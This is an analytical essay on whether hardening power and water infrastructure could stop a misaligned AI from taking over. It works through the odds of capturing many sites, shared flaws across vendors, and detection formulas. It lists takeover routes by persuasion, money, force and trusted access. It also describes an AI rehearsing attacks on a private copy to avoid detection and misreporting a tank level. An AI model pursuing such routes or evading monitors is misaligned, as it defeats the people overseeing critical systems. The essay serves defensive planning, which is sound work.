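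The security veteran expected little benefit until the software was very close to perfect, because an advanced AI could find very subtle bugs and would attack whatever nobody had hardened. Owners would therefore have to finish hardening their systems before the AI appeared. They would not finish in time at ordinary replacement rates, since most of today's old controllers will still be in use in 2030.

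The researcher answered that breaking into one program still sometimes gives an attacker the whole machine, but less and less often, because other layers of protection confine the damage. The veteran distinguished two kinds of layer. Some only slow an attacker down, which helps if the attacker needs days to plan each step but not if it needs seconds. Others can each stop the attack, so the attacker must defeat them all. But several of these layers often depend on the same operating-system kernel, and one flaw in the kernel can disable them together.

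Outside evidence partly supports each side of the argument. The HACMS trials suggest that a small verified component can withstand attacks by skilled testers, but the guest escapes of 2026 show how often the large, ordinary kernels beneath cloud services fail. It seems realistic to make a few small components nearly perfect, but not a utility's whole network. How much those components would help depends on how many sites an attacker has to capture.

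### One hundred sites

Suppose that a country has 100 important power and water sites, and that each has a 99% chance of resisting a determined AI. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that every site holds is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%

An AI that needs only one site therefore succeeds 63% of the time, even though each site is very well protected. For a 95% chance that all 100 sites hold, each would need about a 99.95% chance of resisting. The veteran is right about an attacker that wants to black out any town rather than a particular one.

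To gain lasting control, an AI may need to capture many sites at once. Suppose it must capture 30 particular sites, such as the data centres it runs in and the substations and gas stations that supply them. Suppose also that these sites are less well protected, and that the AI has a 5% chance of capturing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of capturing all 30 is 0.05³⁰, which is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Even if any 30 of the country's 100 sites would be enough, and all 100 were this weak, the chance would be less than one in a trillion.

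Now suppose that all 30 sites use the same gateway, and that the 5% is the chance that the AI finds a flaw in it. One flaw then opens every site, so the AI's chance of capturing all 30 rises from almost zero to 5%, even though each site is as well protected as before.

### Why different products help

Owners could reduce this danger by dividing the 30 sites equally between several makes of gateway. The table assumes that each make has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can use.

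| Makes of gateway | Chance that all 30 sites fall | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 79% |

Using products from more manufacturers increases the chance of some disruption but greatly reduces the chance of losing everything. That trade-off suits a country worried about takeover, but it is less attractive to a single utility, which has to train its staff on each product and buy spares for it. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third manufacturers, so neighbouring utilities could each use a single product but choose different manufacturers. Fifty towns buying together could approve products from three manufacturers instead of one.

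However, different brands may contain the same parts. If all three gateways run Linux, a flaw in its kernel could let an attacker into all of them. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the chance of losing all 30 sites is at least 1%, however many brands the owners buy. Even products with no code in common may use the same cryptographic mathematics, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that this can fail too. Buyers should ask which kernel, libraries and cryptography each product uses.

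Formally verified implementations can still share a flaw. Buterin describes how ten implementations of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and all have the same fatal flaw. He thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's implementations, but the proofs could not rule it out. If the specification omits a property, every implementation that meets the specification may lack that property too. To catch such omissions, two teams could write separate specifications for the most important gateways and investigate every difference.

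The AI models are another shared part. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, warns against enormous data centres that are copies of one another and probably run the same thing. If one model schedules the pumps at all 30 sites, whatever makes it misaligned at one site may make it misaligned at the others. Using different gateways would help only if they restricted what the model could do.

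### Routes that hardening leaves open

Even perfect software at every site would leave a misaligned AI at least four other routes:

- **Persuasion:** It could convince ministers or managers that giving it control is safe and that anyone preparing a defence is a crank.
- **Money:** It could earn or steal enough to buy power stations and data centres through companies that look ordinary.
- **Military force:** Soldiers or drones under its command could occupy a power station and make the staff run it.
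- **Legitimate access:** Operators who trust it could put it in charge, after which it would not need to break in.

### Prevention, delay and detection

Hardening can prevent specific outcomes at specific sites. A dosing pump can be made too small to deliver a poisonous dose, and a one-way link can stop an intruder on the office network from sending commands into the plant. A verified gateway can block some commands as long as its trusted base is sound. Hardening cannot prevent all disruption, as the 37% shows, or a takeover that uses one of the other four routes. It could plausibly prevent an AI from seizing many sites over a network if those sites share no important flaw, but no country appears close to that yet.

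Hardening is more likely to delay an attacker than to stop it. Suppose an AI makes one serious attempt a month, each with an independent 5% chance of success. On average, it needs 20 months to succeed. If better protection cuts the chance per attempt to 1%, it needs 100 months. Over the six months that Kokotajlo worries about, its chance of success falls from 26% to 6%.

Those months are useful if people spend them improving alignment methods, replacing the model or finishing hardening other sites. They are much less useful if the AI is also becoming more capable, because its chance of success then rises with each attempt. A copy that works a thousand times faster could also make its attempts in an afternoon. The delay would then come mostly from steps that software cannot speed up, such as getting a person to visit the pumping station.

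**Detection.** Making attacks fail more often also makes them easier to detect, since each failure may leave a trace. Suppose that an AI keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody notices and stops it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and staff notice a failed attempt with probability d, its overall chance of success is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Staff notice 10% of failures | Staff notice 50% of failures |
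|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |

Against a weak system, better monitoring helps only a little, because the AI often succeeds before it makes a mistake. Hardening and monitoring work much better together. In the table, the AI has at least a 9% chance of succeeding against either one alone, and a 2% chance against both.

The formula assumes that noticing an attack stops it, which requires someone with the authority to disconnect the system and a plant that can run without it. It also assumes that failed attempts leave traces the owner can see. An AI could practice on a copy of the gateway on its own computers, fail there thousands of times, and attack the real one only when it had a method that worked. Owners can make this harder by keeping their settings private and changing them, but anyone can buy the same product.

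Detection is hardest when the AI already has permission to operate the equipment. The AI that schedules the pumps for the hilltop tank causes no failed logins, and its commands come from the right account. Staff would have to notice that the commands were harmful, for example by comparing the tank's gauge with the level the AI reports.
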